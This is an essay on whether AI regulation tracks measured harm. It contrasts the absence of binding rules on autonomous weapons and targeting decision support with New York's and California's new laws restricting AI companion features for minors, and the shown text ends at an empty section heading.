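# Why regulatory scrutiny of AI applications diverges from their measured harms

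## What would it mean for AI rules to match the harm AI does?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely by what people use it for. A hiring tool, a chatbot for teenagers and a program that picks out bombing targets can share much of their technology, yet they face different rules, and some face none written specifically for AI. The usual justification is that uses that threaten more harm should face stricter rules. How well laws follow that principle matters more as their number grows. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that US state legislatures had more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and that almost 150 of them became law.

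Two events of autumn 2026 lie near opposite ends of the range. On 28 October, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that forbids companies to expose anyone under 18 to a dozen "unsafe" features of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for a continuing personal relationship. These features include flattery and the suggestion that the chatbot has emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). On 21 November, a UN weapons conference in Geneva closed without starting negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The delegates gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*).

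Both parts of the common claim that the law is strict about chatbots and absent from the battlefield are wrong, or at least too simple. Still, the contrast between the two suggests strange priorities. From January 2027, a company whose chatbot flatters a fifteen-year-old in Albany will risk a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation under the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), while no treaty on autonomous weapons restrains the maker or user of a machine that kills.

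### What the usual comparison gets wrong

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds armed forces whatever technology they use. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime whether or not a computer recommended the attack. European legislators relied on this law when they excluded military systems from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for the use of lethal force.

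The exclusion also depends on a system's purpose rather than its software. A military image-recognition system comes under the Act if a police force takes it over, and so does a product that a vendor markets to both the military and civil authorities.

Much of the dispute in Geneva was about whether the older law is enough. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that most of the participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Even a successful treaty might not cover targeting decision support, which armies also use. These AI systems propose or rank targets for a person to approve, so a definition of autonomous weapons based on the absence of human intervention does not obviously cover them.

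On the civilian side, New York's ban protects minors, so a company may still offer adults flattery, endearments and a simulated relationship once it has checked their age. But Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* sets out duties that have applied since 5 November 2025 whatever the user's age. Companies must detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, direct the user to crisis services, and interrupt long sessions with regular notices.

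General law also applies to chatbots, just as the law of war applies to weapons. Levy notes that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they relied on their ordinary consumer protection statutes. A fair comparison therefore has to compare the AI-specific laws for chatbots and weapons while taking into account the general law that covers each. This leaves a puzzle that is narrower than the popular version and, if anything, harder to explain. Legislators have written special limits for AI that talks with children, but governments have so far not agreed on special limits for AI that selects people to attack. The question is whether harm explains this difference.

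### Attention is not strictness

"Scrutiny" covers two things, and a use of AI can receive much of one and little of the other. Legislative attention is how much lawmakers work on a use, which can be measured by counting bills, enacted laws, hearings and lawsuits by public authorities. Stringency is how much a legal text demands of those who make or use a system.

State laws on deceptive AI-made campaign material show why counting laws can be a misleading way to measure regulatory attention. Curl and Rozenshtein report that more than half of US states have passed such laws. Some require a disclaimer and others ban distribution, but a count treats them the same. Federal courts have also blocked Hawaii's and California's election deepfake laws on free-speech grounds, so a count can include laws that look strict but have no force.

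Autonomous weapons illustrate the same point from the opposite direction. Diplomats have met about them for years but have so far produced no binding text. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states were content to talk "for the 14th year".

The number of bills on a topic also depends on who is legislating. US states write consumer protection law and do not command the armed forces, so their 1,200 bills could hardly have included many on military targeting, however worried state lawmakers were. The bills' focus on chatbots rather than weapons therefore partly reflects the powers the constitution gives states, which makes it an imperfect measure of what lawmakers care about.

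### Measured, expected and avoidable harm

Measured harm is injury, death, loss or unfair treatment that someone has recorded and linked to an AI use with some evidence. It is the best-supported of the available quantities, but also the most backward-looking. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed. A tally of past casualties would therefore rank autonomous weapons low, but few people on either side in Geneva would accept it as an estimate of what such weapons could do.

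Expected harm is meant to cover what the record leaves out. It is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = exposures × probability of harm per exposure × average severity

An exposure is one occasion on which the use could hurt someone, such as one patient assessed or one month of chatting. Avoidable harm is the part of the expected harm that a given rule would remove. The distinction matters because one use can easily have more expected harm than another but less avoidable harm.

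Suppose hospitals everywhere use an AI assistant to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and far fewer people use an AI dieting coach. Legislators have proposed one rule for each. The hospital rule would add a warning, which busy nurses will mostly dismiss. The diet rule would make the coach refuse to give advice on starvation diets. The figures below are invented.

| | Hospital assistant | Dieting coach |
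|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Probability of harm per exposure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases of harm per year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average severity (days of healthy life lost) | 10 | 4 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 days | 2,000 days |
| Share of harm the rule removes | 5% | 60% |
| Avoidable harm | 500 days | 1,200 days |

The hospital assistant does five times as much total harm as the dieting coach, but the rule for the dieting coach prevents more than twice as much harm as the rule for the hospital assistant. On these numbers, a legislature with time for only one of these bills should pass the one for the dieting coach, though an observer who saw only the row for expected harm would accuse it of focusing on a minor problem. The ranking is sensitive to the weakest figure in the table, the 5% of the hospital assistant's harm that the warning notice removes.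 If the notice removed more than 12%, the order would flip.

The table also gives a third ranking, by risk to the individual. A person loses an average of 0.004 days of healthy life per exposure to the coach, against 0.001 for the hospital assistant, so the coach is four times as dangerous by this measure. People who ask how dangerous an application is usually mean this individual risk. That is a reasonable question, but it leaves out how many people use the application.

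Avoidable harm is hard to estimate because it depends on both the use and the rule, and on what people would do instead. Banning the hospital assistant outright would not avoid all 10,000 days of harm, because nurses would go back to sorting patients unaided and would make mistakes of their own. Curl and Rozenshtein make this point about automated decisions generally, noting that a restriction adopted because of a system's bias may hand the decision back to people, who have biases too. Likewise, the avoidable harm from a military targeting system depends on how the army would have chosen targets without it. Estimates of avoidable harm also leave out the benefits lost because of a rule. Strict limits on what chatbots may discuss could leave them too cautious to be of much use as tutors or research assistants, and that loss has to be weighed against the harm avoided.

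The formula has problems that more data won't fix. It requires a common unit for severity, which some harms lack. Days of healthy life lost can measure injuries, but not the harm to a job applicant whom a biased program rejected. Researchers have catalogued at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so whether the applicant was harmed at all can depend on the definition.

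Average harm can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected harm as the certainty of killing one person, but hardly anyone treats the two alike. Multiplying the probability of harm by its size also does not account for who bears the risk. The people endangered by a targeting system are not its users, never chose it, and gain nothing from it.

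### Risk regulation and the AI Act

Lawyers call rules that address harm before it happens "risk regulation". Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, describes it as a set of goals and a set of tools. The goals are to prevent, reduce or mitigate significant risks, usually from complex technologies. Risk regulation typically focuses on the total outcome across society, whereas a lawsuit looks at one victim and one wrongdoer. Some of the tools are precautionary, such as bans, licences, and "sandboxes" in which a firm may try out a product under supervision. Others require developers to assess and reduce risks. A third group applies once a product is in use, such as monitoring and licences that an agency can revoke.

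Regulating by risk does not guarantee that rules will follow expected harm. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to federal food law in 1958, in effect banned any additive that research had shown might cause cancer. Any probability above zero was enough, no matter how many people were exposed. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, also risk regulation, instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before regulating it, which meant estimating the risk and weighing costs.

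Kaminski is wary of the whole approach. It tends to assume that people will adopt a technology and to focus on fixing it, it handles hard-to-count harms badly, it can make a political choice look technical, and it seldom compensates people who are injured. The objections about hard-to-count harms and hidden political choices also apply to any attempt to grade laws by a formula, because whoever picks the unit of severity decides which harms the formula can count, and that decision is partly political.

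The AI Act, whose draft Kaminski traces to European product-safety law, is the best-known attempt to apply the approach to AI. It sorts uses by risk and prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring and systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Providers of systems for "high-risk" uses, including many in hiring, credit, education and policing, must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before they put the system on the market. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most other uses carry few or no new duties, and makers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is the formula above without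 the exposures. It includes the scale of use separately, among the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list.

### A scale of stringency

Comparing an EU regulation, a New York statute and the absence of a treaty requires a common measure. A five-point scale based on the obligations each text imposes is crude but workable.

| Score | What AI-specific law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
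| 0 | Nothing: the text expressly excludes the use | Military systems under the AI Act |
| 1 | Disclosure only | Notice that a user is talking to a chatbot, under the AI Act |
| 2 | Duties on design or use | Crisis referral for users of AI companions of any age in New York |
| 3 | Assessment or approval before use | Hiring systems in the AI Act's high-risk group |
| 4 | Prohibition of some or all of the use | Flattery of minors by AI companions in New York |

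Each score measures the strictest requirement that a text sets for a particular group of people. The same companion app in New York therefore scores 4 for a fifteen-year-old and 2 for an adult who has passed the age check. A zero means legislators deliberately excluded the use. If they have never considered it, the score should be blank, because they may have been indifferent, unaware or too busy.

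The scores only rank strictness, so a 4 is not twice as strict as a 2, and averages mean little. Scores at the top of the scale are especially easy to misread, because a ban on one narrow feature scores 4, while a regime that requires every developer to obtain approval before launch scores 3, even though the approval regime may well cost the industry more and prevent more harm. The scale also leaves out enforcement and all general law, so the zero for military systems does not mean that armies can use them without legal limits.

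On these measures, rules match harm if uses where a feasible rule would prevent more harm tend to have stricter rules. A use with a large avoidable harm should not score 0 or 1 while one with very little scores 4. A rough ordering is a fairer test than strict proportion because severity has no agreed unit and the scale only ranks. Legislative attention should instead be compared with expected harm, because lawmakers have to decide what to look into before anyone has drafted a rule whose effects they could estimate.

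## What rules govern AI in military targeting?

Military systems score 0 under the AI Act because Article 2(3) exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers companies as well as armies, so a contractor that analyses drone footage for a defence ministry is also exempt.

In recital 24 of the EU AI Act, legislators gave reasons for excluding military AI that have little to do with how dangerous it is. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and defence policy has its own chapter. Only the claim that international law is a better fit concerns the use of force itself. The zero therefore partly reflects the limits of the EU's powers, not a judgement that targeting software is harmless.

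The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrower for suppliers than for armies. When a vendor sells a product to both an army and a police force, the product has to comply with the Act, but the army's use of it remains exempt. A relief agency that borrows a military system, even temporarily, must make sure the system complies. But an army can buy an ordinary civilian product and use it to look for targets, with or without modifying it, and the Act does not cover that use.

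Some of the Act's civilian duties may still affect military AI indirectly, because a company that documents and tests a general-purpose model for the European market may license the same model to a defence ministry. But those duties concern civilian risks, and the Act does not require anyone to test whether the model can distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3 of the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, excludes "matters relating to national defence", as the organisation's founding statute of 1949 already did. Governments also need not apply the convention to national security, provided they still respect international law, including human rights law. The defence exclusion has no such condition, though states are still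 bound by their other treaty obligations.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has no general statute on AI in weapons. Its main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than keeping a "human in the loop", which is how people often describe it. A commander might meet it by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may operate, without approving each strike.

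The directive's strongest safeguard is a senior review. Before the Pentagon develops an autonomous weapon, and again before it fields one, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that testing has shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review that every weapon undergoes.

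Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Some are operator-supervised defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or a base. Others use non-lethal means against equipment, such as jamming a radar. The exemption that matters most for targeting covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's definition still allows software in these weapons to find, identify and prioritise potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention.

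That nearly describes targeting decision support. If the software counts as part of a weapon, the directive's general requirements on design and testing apply, but the senior review does not. If it is only an analysis tool that sends coordinates to a separate weapon, even the general requirements may not apply. Targeting decision support therefore scores at most 2 on the stringency scale, compared with 3 for an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval.

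Both scores are generous, because the directive is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the secretary of defense only to notify Congress of changes within 30 days. The 2023 version was still the reference in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in a contract with the Pentagon.

### One target, from proposal to strike

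International humanitarian law covers much more than any of these texts. Its most complete rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core principles of distinction and proportionality as binding customary law.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the practical duties that support both principles, such as doing everything feasible to verify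 a target and calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. Article 36 also requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure for this weapons review, and states need not publish the result.

To see what these rules leave out, suppose an army's software combines drone video with intercepted phone signals and flags a farmhouse as a possible enemy command post. The farmhouse is one of 60 proposed targets a duty officer must check in an eight-hour shift before passing the sound ones to a commander.

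| Step | Rule that applies | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The army buys the software | Weapons review, if the software counts as a means or method of warfare | Whether it counts, and what error rate is acceptable |
| The software proposes the farmhouse | No specific rule for the software's output | How good the data must be, and how confident the software must be before a person sees the proposal |
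| The officer checks the proposal | Distinction, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target | How long the check must take, and whether the officer needs evidence that did not come from the software |
| Staff estimate civilian casualties | Proportionality | How many deaths are excessive |
| The commander approves | Criminal liability for unlawful attacks | How to treat a commander who trusted a wrong recommendation in good faith |
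| A crew carries out the strike | Duty to cancel if the target proves to be wrong | Whether anyone is still in a position to notice |
| Investigators look into the strike | Duty to investigate suspected war crimes | Whether anyone had to keep a record of the software's proposal |

Legal rules cover nearly every step of military targeting, and the obligations fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out the attack. No specific standard exists for the software or for the pace at which people work with it.

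The time an officer has for each proposal affects how many errors get through. Suppose, using invented figures, that the officer reviews 60 proposals in a shift, at eight minutes each. If one in ten is wrong and the officer catches two thirds of the errors, two wrong proposals get through. Now the army doubles the list to 120, which leaves four minutes each, and the officer catches only half the errors. Six wrong proposals get through, three times as many as before. No treaty or directive described so far gives the army a way to decide which of the two shifts is unacceptable, since a person has checked every target in both.

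This is hard to address under humanitarian law, which mostly applies to attacks one at a time. A prosecutor who examined any one of the six mistakes might find that an officer checked the evidence in good faith and a commander had no reason to doubt it. The problem appears only when the mistakes are considered together, as they would be under risk regulation in Kaminski's sense.

Defenders of the existing law can reasonably argue that the "everything feasible" standard becomes stricter as armies gain better means of checking. An army that knows its software is wrong one time in ten has to take that into account, and the duty to take precautions also binds the senior officers who plan attacks, which could include those who set the pace. On this reading, the law already forbids the second shift. To enforce it, however, someone outside the army would have to learn the error rate and the pace,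 and none of the rules in the table requires the army to disclose either.

With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves the mission before there is a particular target. Suppose the same army sends an armed drone over the district for two hours to destroy any vehicle that matches the profile of a rocket launcher. Nobody looks at the vehicle before the drone strikes it, so the commander has to make the legal judgements about distinction and proportionality in advance, for every vehicle the drone might meet. The limits on area, duration and type of target matter most because they determine how much the commander can foresee.

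This second case attracts nearly all the special rules and negotiations. The Pentagon reserves its senior review for it, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed it for more than a decade. Yet a person's approval is a poor measure of safety, because a drone confined to an empty stretch of desert could endanger fewer civilians than a hurried officer approving strikes on a list of houses.

### The Geneva talks

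The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that governments extend by adding a protocol for each kind of weapon. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Its group of experts had worked since 2023 under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

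*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of the definition in that report. The group's definition depends on the absence of intervention by an operator, and it excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. The talks therefore do not cover targeting decision support such as the officer's list of 60 houses, however little time the officer spends on each house.

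The experts did agree that states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They also agreed that states should guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Much of this would be just as useful for systems that support targeting decisions. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, objected that the group had mostly restated general principles and had agreed on no specific prohibitions. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict.

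Governments came to the November review conference with incompatible plans for what should follow. The United States wanted a non-binding document that states could put into practice at once and revise as technology changed. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the responsible committee, proposed a compromise with a draft protocol by 2028.

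| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state proposal | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair's proposal | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

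Russia went further than the United States in resisting a mandate. JURIST notes that Russia cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying that Russia also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never adopted an agenda and did its work informally.

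Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft grew weaker on the last night. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and then simply "an instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

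The experts have two sessions in 2027, in March and in August and September, and must recommend in a 2028 report whether governments should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". It does go further than the earlier mandate, which covered only elements of a text rather than the text itself. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Its disappointment seems better founded than the Swiss optimism, because the 2028 decision will still require consensus, which gives the two governments that resisted binding rules a veto.

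Treaty supporters have won overwhelming majorities at the UN General Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution called on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a more direct call to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, although a committee vote is not strictly comparable to a vote of the full Assembly. 日本時事新聞 lists the opponents in the committee vote as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained. The Assembly can pass such resolutions by majority because they don't bind anyone.

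Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as governments did with cluster munitions in the Oslo Process that ended in 2008. Nobody could veto it, but it would bind only those who joined. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, the treaty might prevent only a small part of the expected harm, at least at first. Campaigners for such treaties reply that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among states that never sign. The convention's best precedent is a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it.

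### When the supplier sets the limit

The sharpest American dispute of 2026 over limits on military AI concerned a contract, since there was no treaty and the Pentagon could rewrite its own directive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy directing officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, a term incompatible with Anthropic's restrictions.

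In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop its restrictions. The Pentagon said it would otherwise cancel the contract, and threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on the 26th. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which Congress had created to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

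Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. The courts based these early rulings on free speech and procurement law, and did not have to decide whether an AI model may select people to attack.

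Pentagon officials said that they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and that a private company should not have a say in how an elected government fights its wars. Their case is a serious one, because voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a supplier that can forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid something the public wants. However, Anthropic was declining to sell a particular service, and the government was free to buy from someone else.

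Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work and published part of the wording. The contract allows all lawful purposes. It cites Directive 3000.09 and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the directive requires appropriate human judgment, which is a looser standard than control, so it is unclear how much the clause forbids. OpenAI answered that the contract fixes the policies in force when the parties signed, and that its models would run only in the cloud, which makes them impractical for a weapon that must act without a connection.

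The episode shows that a contract is a fragile substitute for law. Anthropic's restriction covered one company's product and one customer, and it lost most of its effect once a competitor accepted different terms. It also had the same gap as the Geneva definition, because Anthropic objected only to targeting in which no person would approve the target. Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the work Claude was already doing for the Pentagon.

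## What rules govern AI companions?

Unlike the rules on military targeting, the newest laws on AI companions regulate the software's output, including the tone of a single sentence. New York's law goes furthest.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition doesn't require companionship, so ChatGPT seems to fit it as easily as a virtual girlfriend app.

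The exemptions are narrow. Companies may use any chatbot internally, but a customer service bot or a research and technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. A homework helper that will also discuss a break-up is therefore covered. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no court or regulator has yet confirmed this reading of the text.

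The twelve features that the law bans for minors fall roughly into six groups.

| Group | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about its mechanical nature |
| Relationships | Imply a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general lists in regulations |
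| Emotional style | Give personal opinions or make emotional appeals; flatter the user; raise the user's emotions unprompted |
| Memory | Use health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; produce sexually explicit material |
| Isolation and overuse | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement ahead of safety guardrails |

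The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) sets the same maximum penalty for chatbots that flatter users as for those that promote suicide. As introduced, the bill banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text bans all of it. The final text also omits two of the original bans, one on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" and one on features that encourage serious physical harm to other people.

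### Age checks and penalties in New York

A company may legally offer the features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. A company that never checks users' ages must therefore remove the features for everyone.

The compulsory age checks can work alongside a standard based on "actual knowledge", because the standard protects a company whose check wrongly passed a fifteen-year-old as an adult. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business lobby's statement on an earlier draft, objected that the two contradict each other.

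Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, a company may accept a user's word about their age only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer at least two ways of proving age, one of which either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

Only the attorney general can sue under the new law. The first version would have let injured users sue too, and would have presumed that a chatbot which encouraged self-harm had contributed to the injury. Besides the penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, a court can order a company to pay damages, give up its profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

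The law does not define a violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a chatbot flatters 1,000 teenagers ten times each, the maximum would be $25 million if the court counted 1,000 violations and $250 million if it counted 10,000.

Bot Mutiny notes that a news report gave the law's starting date as 1 June 2027 instead of 1 January, and that the governor filed an approval memo with the bill. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will amend them, so the date could still change.

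### One reply, read at 15 and at 35

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a chemistry test went badly and that a friend called Maya has stopped speaking to them. The reply has seven parts.

| Part of the reply | If the user is 15 |
|---|---|
| It explains the equation the user got wrong | Lawful |
| It remarks that losing a friend is painful for most people | Probably lawful, as a direct response to what the user raised |
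| It adds that the news has made it sad | Barred: human emotions |
| It calls the user the cleverest person it knows | Barred: flattery |
| It gives its own opinion that Maya is jealous | Barred: personal opinion |
| It asks whether the user is still sleeping badly, as they mentioned last week | Barred: old health information |
| It suggests keeping the conversation from their parents | Barred: secrecy |

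The new law allows all seven for a 35-year-old who has passed the age check. It would also allow worse conduct, because its bans on promoting suicide and disordered eating, like its ban on flattery, don't apply to verified adults. For protection, adults have to rely on general law and on New York's earlier companion law, Article 47, which requires crisis referrals and regular notices.

Article 47 may not help an adult who uses a general-purpose chatbot. It excludes systems that people use "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The new law's exemption for such tools is much narrower, but its bans do not apply once a company has confirmed that a user is an adult. A company could also argue that its general assistant falls outside Article 47. The score of 2 for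 adults in New York is therefore reliable for an app sold as a companion but doubtful for the chatbots that most people use.

The memory rule could also harm the children it is meant to protect. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to hurt herself, and on Wednesday asks how many painkillers are in a normal dose, Monday's message is the best reason to treat Wednesday's question with care. But the ban covers that message because it is health information from an earlier session, and there is no exception for safety. The attorney general could presumably choose not to enforce the rule in such a case, but a cautious company might still erase the message.

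Some of the other categories have unclear boundaries. Levy reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, telling a pupil that they asked a great question might count as flattery, though telling them that their answer is right surely would not.

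### California's risk assessments and audits

California regulated AI companions earlier and has since rewritten its rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first enacted companion law with protections specifically for minors.

California's definition is narrower than New York's. The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* covers only systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". For users of every age, a company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must keep a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. For users it knows to be minors, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps against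 sexual content. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is far more demanding. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks of any new or substantially changed companion chatbot before releasing it, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must document how it tested for each and take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

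A company that admits minors must also start them on restrictive settings that only a parent can change. These switch off push notifications and most long-term memory, and limit chatting to an hour per session and two hours a day. The company must take "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen further behaviours, including romantic interest, claims of consciousness, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and attempts to diagnose an illness.

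Many of these overlap with New York's list, but California gives a company a defence if it took sensible precautions and its chatbot still broke a rule. New York's text has no such defence. California also bars flattery only when it is excessive and out of proportion to the context. Its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, and that exception would cover the girl who asked about painkillers.

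Under the California statute, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. If it learns that a child has gone on to serious self-harm because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) made the first duty sound stricter than it is by reporting that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

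Companies must complete their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and repeat it every two years. Businesses with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could spare many specialist companion apps. The auditor's report stays confidential, but the company must send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause.

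California's penalties are easier to predict than New York's. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting on their behalf, can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. The amendment that deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors has no starting date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main replacements start six months later. Unless another provision covers the interim, California will not require break reminders for minors or have a companion-specific rule on sexual content for them in the first half of 2027.

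Both states also require less of companies that exclude minors. A Californian operator that does so avoids the risk assessment, the audit and nearly every other requirement, though it must check users' ages and publish how it does this. In New York, a company that verifies users' ages and turns away minors can leave its product unchanged. How much harm the laws prevent will therefore depend partly on where the excluded teenagers go.

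### The other states and Congress

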